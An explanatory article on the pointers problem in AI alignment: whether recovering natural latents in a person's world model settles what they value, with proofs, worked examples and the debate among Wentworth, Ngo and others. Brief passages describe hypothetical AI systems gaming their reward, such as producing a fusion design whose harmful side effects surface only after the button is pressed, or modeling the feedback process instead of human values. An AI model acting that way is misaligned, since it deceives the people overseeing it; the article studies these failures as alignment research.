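# Whether recovering the latent variables in a person's world model settles what the person values

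## The pointers problem and what it means to recover a latent

The pointers problem is the problem of saying what the things a person values correspond to, either in the world or in another agent's model of it. It belongs to the theory of rational agents and gets most of its attention from people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. People value friends, trees, and the happiness of strangers. They don't sense these directly, and they can care about them without knowing where every particle is. A friend, as an object of someone's concern, is something that person infers within their own model of the world. Another agent may model the same world differently, and it is then unclear what it would mean for that agent to learn what the person values.

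*The Pointers Problem*, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2020), gave the problem the form in which people now discuss it. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves conditions under which an inferred variable in one agent's model must be recoverable from another agent's model, up to a change of labels. Recovering a variable here means computing its value from the values of the other agent's variables.

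Researchers disagree about how much such a recovery settles. Suppose another mind demonstrably contains the variable a person calls "my friend's mood". Some researchers think that matching variables in this way is most of what it takes to capture what the person values. Others think that the match doesn't determine how good each mood is, or that human values depend on peculiarities of human minds that a different mind would have no reason to learn. Still others think that translating the variables is the wrong aim.

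### World models, latents and evaluations

A world model is a joint probability distribution over many variables that an agent uses to predict and explain what happens. Some of these variables are observables, which here means parts of the world about which two agents make the same predictions. They need not be anyone's raw sense data. A latent variable, or latent, is one that the agent infers and does not directly observe. An agent's ontology is the set of latents it uses to describe the world.

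Trees and moods are latents, and so are very small things such as atoms. Wentworth points out that even a perfect reasoner could not deduce the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it, so describing the world in terms of physics still requires inference.

The evaluation, or utility function, says how good each combination of latent values is for the person. Wentworth models the person as a textbook decision-maker who picks the action a that maximizes

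E[u(X) | do(A = a)],

where X stands for all the variables in the person's world model, u is the evaluation, and E is the average over the person's uncertainty. The "do" marks that the person brings the action about, as opposed to merely learning that it happened. Real people are not textbook decision-makers. Wentworth's reason for using one is that the problem already appears in full for an agent with no biases and no confusion.

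Such an agent can care about things it never thinks about. Suppose u is a sum of many terms, one for each person's happiness, and a decision affects only the third person. The agent can then compare its options by computing only the third term. Similarly, a person can value the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai without ever estimating it, because none of the person's choices predictably changes it.

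The agent may also never find out how well things went. Wentworth gives the example of people who pay to have their names etched on a plaque and launched out of the solar system. They care whether the names are really on the plaque. If someone removed the plaque at the last minute, they might never know, but the outcome would still be worse by their own standards. The E in the formula already allows for this, since an agent that averages over its uncertainty about u doesn't need to learn the actual value of u.

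### Wentworth's argument

The premise is that human values take latents as inputs. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, give friends, cool-looking trees and British pantomime as examples, and note that people cared about such things long before they knew anything about quantum fields. A person's evaluation therefore cannot take complete descriptions of the physical world as input, at least not in any form the person could recognize.

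The inputs cannot be the person's own estimates either. People want others to be happy, not just to look happy. Wentworth gives the example of an AI system that tries to learn a person's values by showing them pictures from possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is happening out of sight. The person sees no sign of it in the few pictures they look at, so they rank that world as highly as an otherwise identical peaceful one. Occasionally a picture does show a mass grave, usually in a news broadcast, and the person ranks that world low. The system may conclude that people prefer genocides to go unreported, because it has fitted the person's estimate of u, which depends on what reaches the news.

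More pictures would help only to a limited extent. Some of what people value depends on what happens inside things that look the same from outside. For example, a smile can express happiness or be a fixed grimace. So even all the data a person will ever have may not determine the latents that matter.

These two points are in tension, because the evaluation is about how things actually are but is a function of variables in the person's model. The tension usually goes unnoticed because the model is good enough that "tree" refers to trees. Wentworth illustrates it with ghosts. Someone may value the happiness of ghosts, and want the ghosts to actually be happy, not merely to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, nothing in the world corresponds to the variable. A perpetual motion machine is another concept that probably has no referent. People who agree on everything up to this point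 disagree about what a helper should do in such cases.

Wentworth then states the problem generally. Given a latent in an agent's world model, which functions of which variables, if any, in the environment or in another world model correspond to it? And what makes something count as a correspondence? The problem gets its name from how latents seem to the agent that has them. "Tree" feels like a pointer to something in the world rather than a variable in a model, and the problem is to say what it points to.

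An AI system meant to help a person may predict poorly if it reasons with the person's world model, but if it reasons with its own, that model may not contain the inputs to the person's evaluation. Wentworth compares the second case to a program that is supposed to imitate grep, the standard tool for searching text, but has no text and no way to accept any. It makes no sense to ask whether such a program has learned grep well or badly, because it has no text to search.

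A reviewer of Wentworth's post found the question important but not especially new. Peter de Blanc had earlier described an "ontological crisis", in which an agent replaces its ontology and must work out what its old goals mean in the new one. In the pointers problem, the two ontologies belong to different agents rather than to one agent at different times. Wentworth also took the name from earlier posts by Abram Demski, another alignment researcher.

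None of this shows that correspondence is hopeless, and Wentworth did not think it was. The concept of a tree picks out a pattern that recurs in many places. Even a very alien mind could notice that examining one tree gives information about the next, and it would have reason to track the pattern to improve its own predictions. This was an intuition in 2020, and the later theorems make part of it precise.

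### Mediation and redundancy

A friend's mood can illustrate the definitions. It is equally likely to be cheerful, anxious or sad, and the friend's face and voice each show it fully. The face also shows whether the friend is squinting because of the light in the room, and the voice also shows whether the friend is hoarse. Squinting and hoarseness each have a probability of one half, independent of each other and of the mood. The face, X₁, consists of the mood and the private noise N₁ (squinting or not), and the voice, X₂, consists of the mood and the private noise N₂ (hoarse or not). There are six possible faces and six possible voices, but only 12 of the 36 pairs can occur, because the face and voice always show the same mood.

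A latent satisfies mediation when the two observables are independent once the latent's value is known. Without knowing the mood, face and voice are not independent, because the chance of a cheerful face together with a cheerful voice is 1/3, while independence would give 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9. If the mood is known to be cheerful, four combinations of squinting and hoarseness remain, each with probability 1/4, which equals 1/2 × 1/2, as independence requires. The same holds for the other two moods, so mood accounts for all the dependence between face and voice.

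A latent satisfies redundancy when each observable alone is enough to infer its value. Mood satisfies this condition too, since it can be inferred from either the face or the voice.

A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent over those observables. Mood is one, but the private noise N₁ fails both conditions. It fails redundancy because the voice carries no information about squinting, so the odds of squinting remain even whatever the voice sounds like. It fails mediation because knowing that the friend is squinting does not change the link between face and voice. Other candidates satisfy only one condition.

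| Latent | Face and voice independent given it? | Computable from the face alone? | Computable from the voice alone? | Natural? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Squinting (N₁) | no | yes | no | no |
| The whole face (X₁) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Sad or not sad | no | yes | yes | no |

The last row fails mediation because someone who is "not sad" could be cheerful or anxious, and the face and the voice still both indicate which.

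Wentworth and Lorell give temperature as a physical example. In a gas at equilibrium, every sizeable chunk gives nearly the same temperature reading, and chunks far enough apart are nearly independent once the temperature is known.

### The two theorems

Models can make the same predictions but work differently inside, a point Wentworth and Lorell take from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probability to every joint outcome of X₁ and X₂ but may agree on nothing else. Alice might explain a run of numbers as rolls of one biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large and messy neural network. Wentworth and Lorell ask what Alice can know about the variables inside Bob's model.

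If a latent Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, then its value determines the value of any latent Λ′ that is redundant over X₁ and X₂.

Wentworth and Lorell describe the reason in terms of information. Whatever X₁ and X₂ share has to pass through the mediator. A redundant latent can be read off either side, so it consists wholly of shared information, and the mediator must contain it. They prove the theorem with diagrams of conditional independence, but when the variables take finitely many values a few lines of probability are enough:

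1. By redundancy there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), with probability 1.
2. Fix Λ at some value. By mediation X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent as well.
3. Let p be the probability that f₁(X₁) takes some value v. Since f₂(X₂) is always equal to it, the probability that both take the value v is p. Since the two are independent, that probability is also p × p.
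4. So p = p², and p is either 0 or 1. With Λ fixed, Λ′ has only one possible value.

The argument needs at least two observables, since with only one there is nothing to set f₁(X₁) against.

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that mediates between the two variables. Alice can guarantee that Bob's latent translates into hers, meaning that hers is a function of his, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if her latent is natural.

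One direction follows from the first theorem. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, and Bob's latent mediates, so his determines hers. The other direction uses the fact that X₁ is itself a mediator, because once X₁ is known it can't vary and is trivially independent of X₂. Bob can therefore use all of X₁ as his latent. Alice's guarantee has to cover that case, so her latent must be a function of X₁. Bob can also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too. These two requirements together are the redundancy condition. Her latent satisfies mediation by assumption, so it is natural.

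**Two natural latents over the same observables are isomorphic.** Each is both a mediator and redundant, so the first theorem applies in both directions and each latent determines the other. The two conditions therefore make a natural latent uniquely recoverable, up to relabelling, whichever model another agent uses.

In the example, suppose Bob's latent is the whole voice, coded as the numbers 1 to 6. By the theorem, Alice's variable, the friend's mood, can be computed from Bob's latent. Two of the six numbers go with a cheerful voice, two with an anxious one and two with a sad one, so merging each pair recovers the mood. If Bob's latent is also natural, it has exactly three values, perhaps called red, green and blue. Three labels can match three moods in six ways, and the corollary doesn't determine which is right. Comparing the two latents on the same faces identifies the right match,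 since both are functions of the face.

Alice has no such guarantee about squinting. If Bob uses the voice as his latent, she can't compute N₁ from it. Recovery is still possible, though. If Bob uses the whole face as his latent, it includes N₁. Even if he uses the voice, he can work out N₁ by looking at the friend's face, which is one of the observables he shares with Alice. The theorem covers only what must be recoverable from every mediating latent, and a particular pair of minds can have much more in common.

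### What the conditions ask for

Discussion under the forum version of *Natural Latents* clarified that mediation is a condition on each agent's model. Bob's model has to treat the observables as independent given his latent, but the condition doesn't require anything of frequencies in the world. The guarantee also applies to every Bob who meets the conditions, whereas with one particular Bob, Alice may just be lucky.

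The "if and only if" also depends on the assumption that Alice's latent mediates. Without it, a constant would qualify, since every latent determines a constant. A less trivial example is "sad or not sad", which is not natural but is redundant, so any mediator determines it. The second theorem therefore does not show that only natural latents are sure to translate. Redundancy alone is enough to make Alice's latent a function of Bob's. If her latent also mediates, it captures everything the two observables share, and when Bob's latent is natural too, each latent is a function of the other.

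A natural latent may also fail to exist. An exact one exists only when some quantity can be read without error from either observable, and the observables are independent once that quantity is known. If the friend's voice occasionally suggests the wrong mood, so that every face can occur with every voice, then only a constant can be read from both without error. Knowing a constant does not make the face and voice independent, so there is no exact natural latent. For this reason, Wentworth and Lorell prove approximate versions of their theorems, with the errors measured in bits.

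Redundancy is slightly at odds with the 2020 argument. That argument was that people value things their data do not determine, such as the feeling behind a smile, but the guarantee here requires a latent to be readable from each of two observables. One commenter on *Natural Latents* made the same point, that people often care about things typical sensors come nowhere near determining. The definition of an observable allows some flexibility, because X₁ and X₂ can be any parts of the world on which the agents' predictions agree. If the friend is good at faking a smile, the face can be replaced by something the friend cannot fake, such as brain activity at two different moments. But the theorems take the observables as given, so somebody still has to find two such parts and show that the mood is readable from each.

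It is unclear how many of the things people value pass the test. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?* Wentworth and Lorell call natural latents a fairly low-level tool. They expected everyday concepts such as cars and trees to rest on several natural latents fitted together, each natural over different variables, but had not yet worked out the construction. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) complains that the usual examples are gases, dogs, teacups and biased coins, and very rarely friendship, loyalty or goodness. The friend's mood does not answer this complaint, because the example makes it natural by stipulating that it shows fully in the face and in the voice.

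### Three things "solving the problem" could mean

People sometimes use the term "pointers problem" for different problems. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Abram Demski, 2021) lists several, so closely related that they can look like one. One is that people cannot evaluate options well enough for anyone to want an AI system simply to optimize their evaluations.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, proposed a simpler division in reply to Wentworth's original post. Ngo expected a very capable AI system to understand what people mean by their words. If so, describing a person's concepts in English would pick out the corresponding variables in the system's model. The separate "motivation problem" would remain of how to make an agent care about a given function of variables in its world model. Ngo gave the example of an alien who comes to share our concept of human happiness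 after a long conversation but may still not care whether humans are happy. Ngo thought this problem was very different from the one raised by a child who believes in ghosts.

Wentworth did not accept the division as it stood. Even if the right variables exist somewhere inside the system, Wentworth answered, people can use them to direct what it does only if they know which ones they are or can single them out some other way. In Wentworth's example, a system is trained to maximize how often a person presses a button, and the person promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion power generator. The system may model exactly what the person means and intends, and still produce a design whose side effects the person will notice only after pressing. Wentworth uses "the pointers problem" to mean the problem of specifying what a person means well enough that the specification could direct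 an AI system, assuming that getting a system to follow a specification is a solved problem.

Between them, Ngo and Wentworth leave three things that "solving the problem" might mean:

1. The AI system can represent the inputs to a person's values. Somewhere in its model there are variables that match the person's latents.
2. The evaluation over those inputs is fixed. For each combination of their values, there is an answer to how good it is for the person.
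3. The AI system acts on that evaluation. Wentworth and Lorell ask for this when they write, in *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, that a system must wire its own goals into the structure that represents human concepts, and do more than keep track of "quoted human concepts".

The theorems bear on the first, finding the variables. Ngo's alien falls short of the third because it understands happiness but is indifferent to it. The second, finding the function of those variables, is easy to overlook because Ngo's motivation problem starts with "a function of variables" already given. Finding the variables does not obviously supply the function. Wentworth's broader use of "pointers problem" includes the function as part of a full specification, but including it does not explain where it comes from.

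The subject here is the step from the first sense to the second. Mediation and redundancy are conditions on probabilities, and neither involves the evaluation u. An AI system might hold a three-valued variable that matches the friend's mood exactly, and it would still have to learn from some other source that cheerful is better than sad, by how much, and what the person would give up to cheer the friend up. This may be easy once the variables are in place, or most of what makes human values hard to specify may lie in the variables themselves.

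## The case that recovering the latents does most of the work

Wentworth thinks the variables are the hard part, and hoped readers of *The Pointers Problem* would take away one thing: "it's not the 'values' part that's conceptually difficult, it's the 'pointers' part."

The friend's mood shows why this is plausible. Someone who knows that a person cares only about the friend's mood has to find three values, one for each mood. Without knowing which features matter, they would have to find a value for each of the 12 possible combinations of face and voice. If the face and the voice each had 20 yes-or-no details instead of one, there would be about 3.3 trillion combinations but still three moods. Choices between gambles don't depend on the zero point or the unit of the scale, so two of the three values can be set by convention. That leaves only the order of the moods to learn, and how far the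 middle one lies between the worst and the best.

In 2022, on episode 15 of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Wentworth made the general argument that a good account of abstraction would rule out nearly all the functions that could otherwise be someone's values. Wentworth compared this to how babies learn words. There are roughly 2 to the power of 2 to the power of a million ways to sort one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples, and learning the right one by brute force would take about 2 to the power of a million examples. Babies need only one or two, so they must already have a short list of candidate concepts. A system with the same list could learn what people care about from far less evidence.

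The evaluation is still not easy to obtain. When Filan suggested that people could tell an AI system what they value, Wentworth replied that people often have no idea what they like, and doubted anyone who names kale salad as their favorite food. The claim is only that a system without the right inputs has nothing to fit such reports to.

### What Wentworth claims, and how confidently

The argument began with natural abstractions, an older and looser idea than natural latents. Natural abstractions are concepts that many different kinds of mind would learn from the same environment. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth asked whether ordinary machine learning might produce a system that shares human values without any special method. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would contain all the information about their values, but picking out those values would be very hard.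 The same is true of trees in a simulation of every molecule in a forest. Yet neural networks trained only to predict often represent trees very simply, for example by the activity of a single neuron.

Wentworth argued that "tree" sums up the information about a tree that matters far away from it, which is what a predictor with limited capacity needs. "Human" does the same for people, and Wentworth expected people to have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. On this basis, Wentworth estimated about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple representation of human values.

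Wentworth later described this figure differently when correcting someone else's summary. Wentworth said the 70% was the chance that the inputs to human values, the things people care about, are natural abstractions and that the general hypothesis about natural abstractions is true. That chance had since risen to at least 85%. Wentworth was less sure that values themselves are a natural abstraction, mainly because they differ so much between cultures. The 2020 text does not make this distinction, and its 70% is for human values themselves. The later claim is weaker, but it is the one that theorems about latents could support, since two people can share the concept of liberty and still disagree about how much of anything else to give up for it.

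Even in 2020, Wentworth did not think that representing human values would be enough. Wentworth put the chance that further training would attach a system's goals to a simple representation of human values, if it had one, at 10–20%. Human feedback is only a proxy for what people want. It would have to be accurate enough for the system to benefit from using its model of human values, but too noisy for the system to model the feedback process instead, and Wentworth warned that there may be no such level of noise. Multiplying the 70% chance that the system has the representation by 10–20% gives 7–14%, in line with Wentworth's overall estimate of about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. By these numbers, most of the risk comes after the values are in the model. This is consistent with "the pointers are the hard part" only because Wentworth counts both finding the representation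 and connecting goals to it as part of pointing.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth also gave a 10–20% chance that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky is basically right to expect AI systems to have ontologies alien to ours. In that case, a system that cared about keeping humans around would keep whatever fitted its own concept of a human, and Wentworth would consider a 99% chance of doom reasonable. If natural abstraction works, most human concepts can be translated, and it becomes possible again to build systems that do what people mean, though it would still be difficult. In the comments, Wentworth did not expect current training methods to point a system reliably at any goal its builders chose.

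### How an evaluation carries over

A utility function attached to the wrong labels can recommend the opposite of what the person wants. Recovering the latents only up to a change of labels doesn't cause this problem as long as both agents can look at the same observables.

Suppose Alice values her friend's mood at −5 when sad, 0 when anxious and 10 when cheerful. Bob's natural latent is again red, green or blue, so there are 3! = 6 ways to match colors to moods. Probabilities don't help choose between the six, because every mood and every color has probability 1/3 and goes with two faces and two voices.

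The choice affects decisions, though. Suppose Alice can leave the friend anxious or take a gamble that makes the friend cheerful with probability p and otherwise sad. If she values cheerful at 10, anxious at 0 and sad at −5, she gambles when 10p − 5(1 − p) > 0, which means p > 1/3. If Bob has the values for sad and cheerful swapped, he gambles only when p < 2/3, and he prefers gambles that are more likely to make the friend sad.

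Alice and Bob look at faces together to find the right match. Bob's latent is red when Alice reads a face as sad and blue when she reads it as anxious.

| Red | Green | Blue | Fits the sad face? | Fits the anxious face? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sad | anxious | cheerful | yes | no |
| **sad** | **cheerful** | **anxious** | **yes** | **yes** |
| anxious | sad | cheerful | no | no |
| anxious | cheerful | sad | no | no |
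| cheerful | sad | anxious | no | yes |
| cheerful | anxious | sad | no | no |

Only one match fits both faces, so Bob's utility function is −5 for red, 10 for green and 0 for blue. He now gambles exactly when Alice would. The general argument has four steps:

1. By redundancy, Alice's latent is a function of the face, Λ_A = f(X₁), and so is Bob's, Λ_B = g(X₁).
2. By the isomorphism result, there is a function φ that turns Bob's labels into Alice's, so Λ_A = φ(Λ_B) with probability 1.
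3. It follows that φ(g(x)) = f(x) for every face x that can occur. Every value of Bob's latent goes with at least one such face, so this equation leaves no freedom in φ.
4. Let Bob's utility function be u_B(b) = u(φ(b)), where u is Alice's. Then u_B(Λ_B) = u(Λ_A) with probability 1.

The last step uses only the translation from Bob's latent to Alice's, so Bob's latent doesn't have to be natural. If he uses the six numbered voices instead of three colors, each number takes the value of the mood it goes with.

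This also means a helper doesn't have to choose between reasoning with the person's poorer model and losing the inputs to the person's evaluation. Bob can predict with his own model and evaluate the results with u_B. Because u_B takes Bob's own variable as its input, his goal concerns the friend's mood directly, and he is not just tracking what Alice means by "cheerful". Wentworth and Lorell make this distinction when they contrast wiring in a goal with tracking "quoted human concepts". Bob still needs Alice, or some other source, to supply the numbers −5, 0 and 10.

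When a natural latent is approximate, the evaluation carries over with errors. Wentworth and Lorell give an example in which Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches usually agree. Someone who has seen only the second batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, so by the theorem the coin's bias determines that majority to within about 0.12 bits.

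With 0.12 bits of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question, the less likely answer has about a 1.6% chance of being right. Mistaking a cheerful friend for a sad one 1.6% of the time would misstate the average utility by about 0.24 on Alice's scale. But bits don't measure how much a mistake matters. If one outcome were worth −10,000, mistaking it for a good one just as often would misstate the average by about 160.

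### Newman's objection and Putnam's permutations

Philosophers have studied similar problems in which nothing fixes the labels. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the physical world, not the nature of the things that have this structure. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman objected in 1928 that such knowledge would tell us little more than how many things the world contains, because given enough objects, some relation among them always has the required structure.

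Wentworth and Lorell require each of two isomorphic latents to determine the other's value in every case. Newman's objection would be serious if they only required the two to have the same structure. The friend's mood has three equally likely values, and so does the remainder when the roll of a fair die is divided by three. Finding that remainder in Bob's model would tell Alice nothing about her friend, but it isn't isomorphic to the mood, because a die roll doesn't determine the mood. Russell replied to Newman in a similar way. He conceded in a letter that he had not really meant that we know only structure, because he had always assumed that the physical world is continuous in space and time with what we perceive.

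Hilary Putnam's permutation argument goes further, because it relabels everything at once. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he showed how to reinterpret "a cat is on a mat" so that "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees, while the sentence stays true in exactly the same circumstances. One objection is that our word "cat" is causally connected to cats and not to cherries. Putnam answered that this claim is just more theory, and that we can reinterpret the words "causal connection" as well.

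In the face-and-voice example, the equivalent would be to relabel the observables along with the latent. Suppose Bob's model swaps the sad and cheerful faces, and the voices too. All 12 possible pairs have a probability of 1/12, so his predictions still match Alice's, and the table no longer determines the right match. Agreement on probabilities can't rule this out. Wentworth and Lorell rule it out by assuming that X₁ is the same part of the world for both agents, so that when Alice looks at a face, Bob's variable is about that face.

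This is easy to accept when a person can show an AI system a photograph, but harder when the person can't read the observables. If the friend fakes smiles and brain activity has to replace the face, Alice can show Bob a brain scan, but she can't say which mood it shows. The equation that fixes φ still has only one solution, but Alice can no longer supply the examples that would reveal it.

### Valued things outside the guarantee

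If Alice's latent is not natural, the theorem doesn't guarantee that everything it captures can be translated. Suppose Alice also dislikes it when the friend has to squint, and counts it as −2. If Bob's goal takes only his own latent, the voice, as input, the best he can do is use the average, −1, whatever the voice sounds like. Because this number is the same for every option, Alice's dislike of the squinting has no effect on what Bob chooses.

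When one pair of observables provides no guarantee, a different pair can provide one. If the friend squints for several minutes, two looks at the face a minute apart will both show the squint. The squint is then redundant across the two looks, so it can be computed from any latent that mediates between them. But someone has to find a suitable pair for each thing that a person values, and there may not be one.

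The hardest cases are those Wentworth stressed in 2020, in which the person will never have data showing whether they got what they wanted. Someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. This is not a counterexample, because observables don't have to be anyone's data. The missing person's happiness might show in two ordinary weeks of their life, which are two parts of the world, and Alice and Bob can agree in their very uncertain predictions about those weeks. But Alice never sees those weeks, so she has to match labels using people she does see, then rely on Bob to represent the missing person's happiness in the same way. It is reasonable to expect this of a mind that generalizes well, but it does not follow from the theorem.

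A passing feeling cannot be recovered if it leaves no trace in any other observable, and people can care about such feelings too.

### Finding the translation

Even if Bob's latent determines Alice's, computing hers from his may be very hard. With three moods, two comparisons were enough. Now suppose the latent consists of 100 independent yes-or-no features, which gives it about 10³⁰ possible values. The theorems do not distinguish between two codes Bob might use. If his code is so scrambled that similar values have unrelated labels, Alice will need about 10³⁰ comparisons to find the whole translation. If he stores each feature separately, a few dozen examples will usually show her which part of the code represents which feature.

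Critics objected in 2023 that Wentworth's earlier theorems covered which information an abstraction contains, but not how a mind encodes it. Wentworth fully agreed, and said that encoding had become the main focus of the work. The critics also complained that the theorems dealt only with infinite limits. That complaint no longer applies, because the 2025 theorems need only two observables and have explicit error bounds, but they still don't cover encoding. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that translation is possible "in principle", and add that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

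On AXRP, Wentworth conceded that a system can perform optimally and still "encrypt everything on the way in", decrypt it on the way out, and have only noise in between. Readable structure must therefore come from something other than good performance. Wentworth expects it to come from training and evolution, which both tend to select solutions that still work after small changes to the system or its data.

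Wentworth and Lorell give another reason to expect different minds to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the observables, so a system that can pass only limited information from one stage to the next will tend to pass on just that variable. This suggests that Bob will represent the mood and leave out the squinting. It doesn't show that his representation will be readable, because an encrypted representation takes up no more space than a plain one.

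Whether the translation is short is therefore a separate question from whether it is faithful. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* separates the two in its hopeful scenario, where human concepts translate faithfully and the translation also "isn't super-long". Wentworth worries that instilling a long translation in a system would take very high precision.

### Concepts more complicated than a mood

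Most everyday concepts are also more complicated than a single natural latent. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, the attempt to cover even a fairly simple clustering model took two sets of latents, each natural only when the other set is known. Even "dog" doesn't fit the basic definition if the observables are single atoms, because almost any atom in a dog could just as well be part of a cat. A large enough piece of the animal does show which it is.

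Concepts such as loyalty and goodness are likely to be harder. *A Test Suite for Concepts* proposes a list of examples for checking new theory, as programmers run a fixed set of tests on new code, so that such cases get attention. The list starts with balls, oranges and a volume of gas, continues with dogs in general and one dog called Fido, and ends with monogamy and consciousness. The author called it far from sufficient and left the constructions for later posts.

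Commenters on the post raised a problem for any attempt to recover the inputs first and the evaluation afterwards. One suggested adding honesty to the list, and asked whether it is dishonest to set a trap that makes ants carry poison home as food. Another asked the same about ambushes in war. A third answered that "honesty" already includes a judgment that the behavior is good, so ambushes are at most a borderline case of dishonesty simply because they are at least sometimes justified.

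If that is right, a system can't fully learn what counts as honest without also learning some of what people think is good. This could help, because a system that recovered the concept would also learn part of the evaluation. But it makes a concept like honesty harder to recover from facts that two agents can agree on before they agree about values. The commenter suspected that the same is true of nearly all human concepts to some degree. The degree must be very small for "tree", but it may be large for many of the concepts people use to say what matters to them.

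### Values as something a person infers

Wentworth and Lorell have since argued that a person also infers the evaluation. In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024), they point out that people often say they thought they wanted something, tried it, and found that they didn't. This sounds like someone revising a belief about their own values. They suggest that the evidence for such beliefs is reward, by which they mean the brain's own signals of enjoyment and disgust.

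Their example is someone who eats escamoles for the first time. The dish tastes good, so the person concludes that it is good. Then they learn that escamoles are ant larvae, feel disgusted and lower their estimate of how good the dish is. Someone else tells them that escamoles are very healthy, and they raise the estimate without any new reward, because they already believe that they value health. Finally, they realize that their automatic aversion to putting insects in their mouth would have produced the disgust whatever their values were. The disgust is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, so they partly reverse the earlier reduction. People reason the same way about ordinary facts when they discover a second explanation for something they observed.

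On this account, a person's values are a latent in the person's own model, and another mind could in principle recover them along with the other latents. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell imagine a video of a computer-generated object that exists nowhere outside the screen. Viewers can still discover a scratch on the object and predict that it will be there later, because the simplest description of all the images is that they show one object. Similarly, a person's values are real exactly to the extent that a single consistent valuation compactly describes the person's reward signals.

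This resembles redundancy, because different stretches of the video reveal the same object. But the argument is about compact description, and Wentworth and Lorell do not show that anyone's values satisfy mediation and redundancy over their reward signals. They also say that the claim could be false. If no consistent valuation describes the signals well, there is nothing for people to estimate. Even if one does, another mind would still have to separate the person's values from everything else that affects the signals, such as a built-in aversion to eating insects.

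## The case that the evaluation stays underdetermined

A helper that has recovered every latent in a person's world model, and knows which of its own labels matches which of the person's, still doesn't know how the person evaluates those latents. The person's choices are the obvious evidence, since someone who maximizes expected utility chooses the option they expect to be better. But an evaluation can fit every choice the person will ever make and still be wrong. People value some things that their choices can't affect. They also make mistakes, which an observer has to distinguish from their goals. And because choices depend on beliefs as well as values, a wrong account of someone's values can still fit their choices if it is paired with a wrong account of their beliefs.

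### Latents that no choice affects

Suppose Alice's evaluation is

u = w₁ × (her friend's happiness) + w₂ × (a stranger's happiness),

and nothing she can do affects the stranger. The expected utility of an action a is then

E[u | do(a)] = w₁ × E[friend's happiness | do(a)] + w₂ × E[stranger's happiness].

The second term is the same for every action, so it cancels whenever Alice compares two of them. If w₁ = 1, she behaves identically whether w₂ is 1 or −1. Someone could watch her for a lifetime without learning whether she wishes the stranger well or ill. This matters once she gets a helper that can affect the stranger, because a helper that settles on w₂ = −1 will try to make the stranger miserable.

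As *The Pointers Problem* notes, this is so even for a perfect reasoner. Giving Alice a little influence over the stranger's happiness barely helps. If her actions can change it by at most a thousandth of a point either way, then w₂ = 1 and w₂ = −1 lead to different choices only when her options differ by no more than two thousandths of a point in the friend's happiness.

### Separating goals from mistakes

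People reason imperfectly, so an observer has to infer both what they want and how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat these as two unknowns. A reward function R scores each action in each situation. A planner p, which contains all the person's skill and biases, turns a reward function into a policy π, a rule for what to do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, so more observation would add nothing.

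The observer still can't work backwards to the reward function. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two, if only the planner that ignores its input and always produces that policy. Suppose Alice always comforts her friend when the friend is sad, and never mocks them. At least four accounts of her fit:

| What Alice wants | How she goes about it |
|---|---|
| a cheerful friend | she picks the best action |
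| a sad friend | she picks the worst action for her goal, every time |
| nothing at all | she follows a fixed habit |
| to perform exactly the actions she performs | she picks the best action, one step at a time |

None of these accounts gets the latents wrong. In all four, Alice reads her friend's mood correctly and the observer knows it.

The second account is the sign-flipped version of the first, and every account has such a version. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that responds to any reward function as p would respond to its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so a person who wants R and pursues it competently behaves exactly like a person who wants −R and works just as competently against it.

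A preference for simple explanations does not rule out the strange accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that produces them. For any pair that yields Alice's policy, a few more lines added to its shortest program will make it compute the policy and then output the pair "wants nothing, follows this policy out of habit". The habit account is therefore at most a few lines longer than the simplest account. The sign-flipped account adds only two minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original.

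Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the account people would accept is much longer than the habit account, because it has to describe human biases in detail. For instance, it has to explain why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This claim is a conjecture, but the result about sign-flipping doesn't depend on it.

Program length depends on the programming language, and the result fails in a language where the single symbol 0 stands for the correct account. But whoever designs such a language must already know the correct account. Counting running time as well as length doesn't make simplicity favor the correct account either, since following a habit takes no longer than the behavior itself.

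### Trading beliefs against values

Alice thinks her friend is equally likely to be ill or well tomorrow. She can arrange free hours that she gets only if the friend is ill, or only if the friend is well. An hour is worth 2 to her if the friend is ill, because she can visit, and 1 otherwise. So in advance, the first kind of hour is worth 1/2 × 2 = 1 to her, and the second kind is worth 1/2 × 1 = 1/2.

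Now imagine someone who puts the chance of illness at 2/3 and values a free hour at 1.5 whether or not the illness occurs. For this person, an hour that is free only in case of illness is worth 2/3 × 1.5 = 1, and an hour that is free only otherwise is worth 1/3 × 1.5 = 1/2. The two people will agree on every choice between such arrangements, although they differ in both their beliefs and their values.

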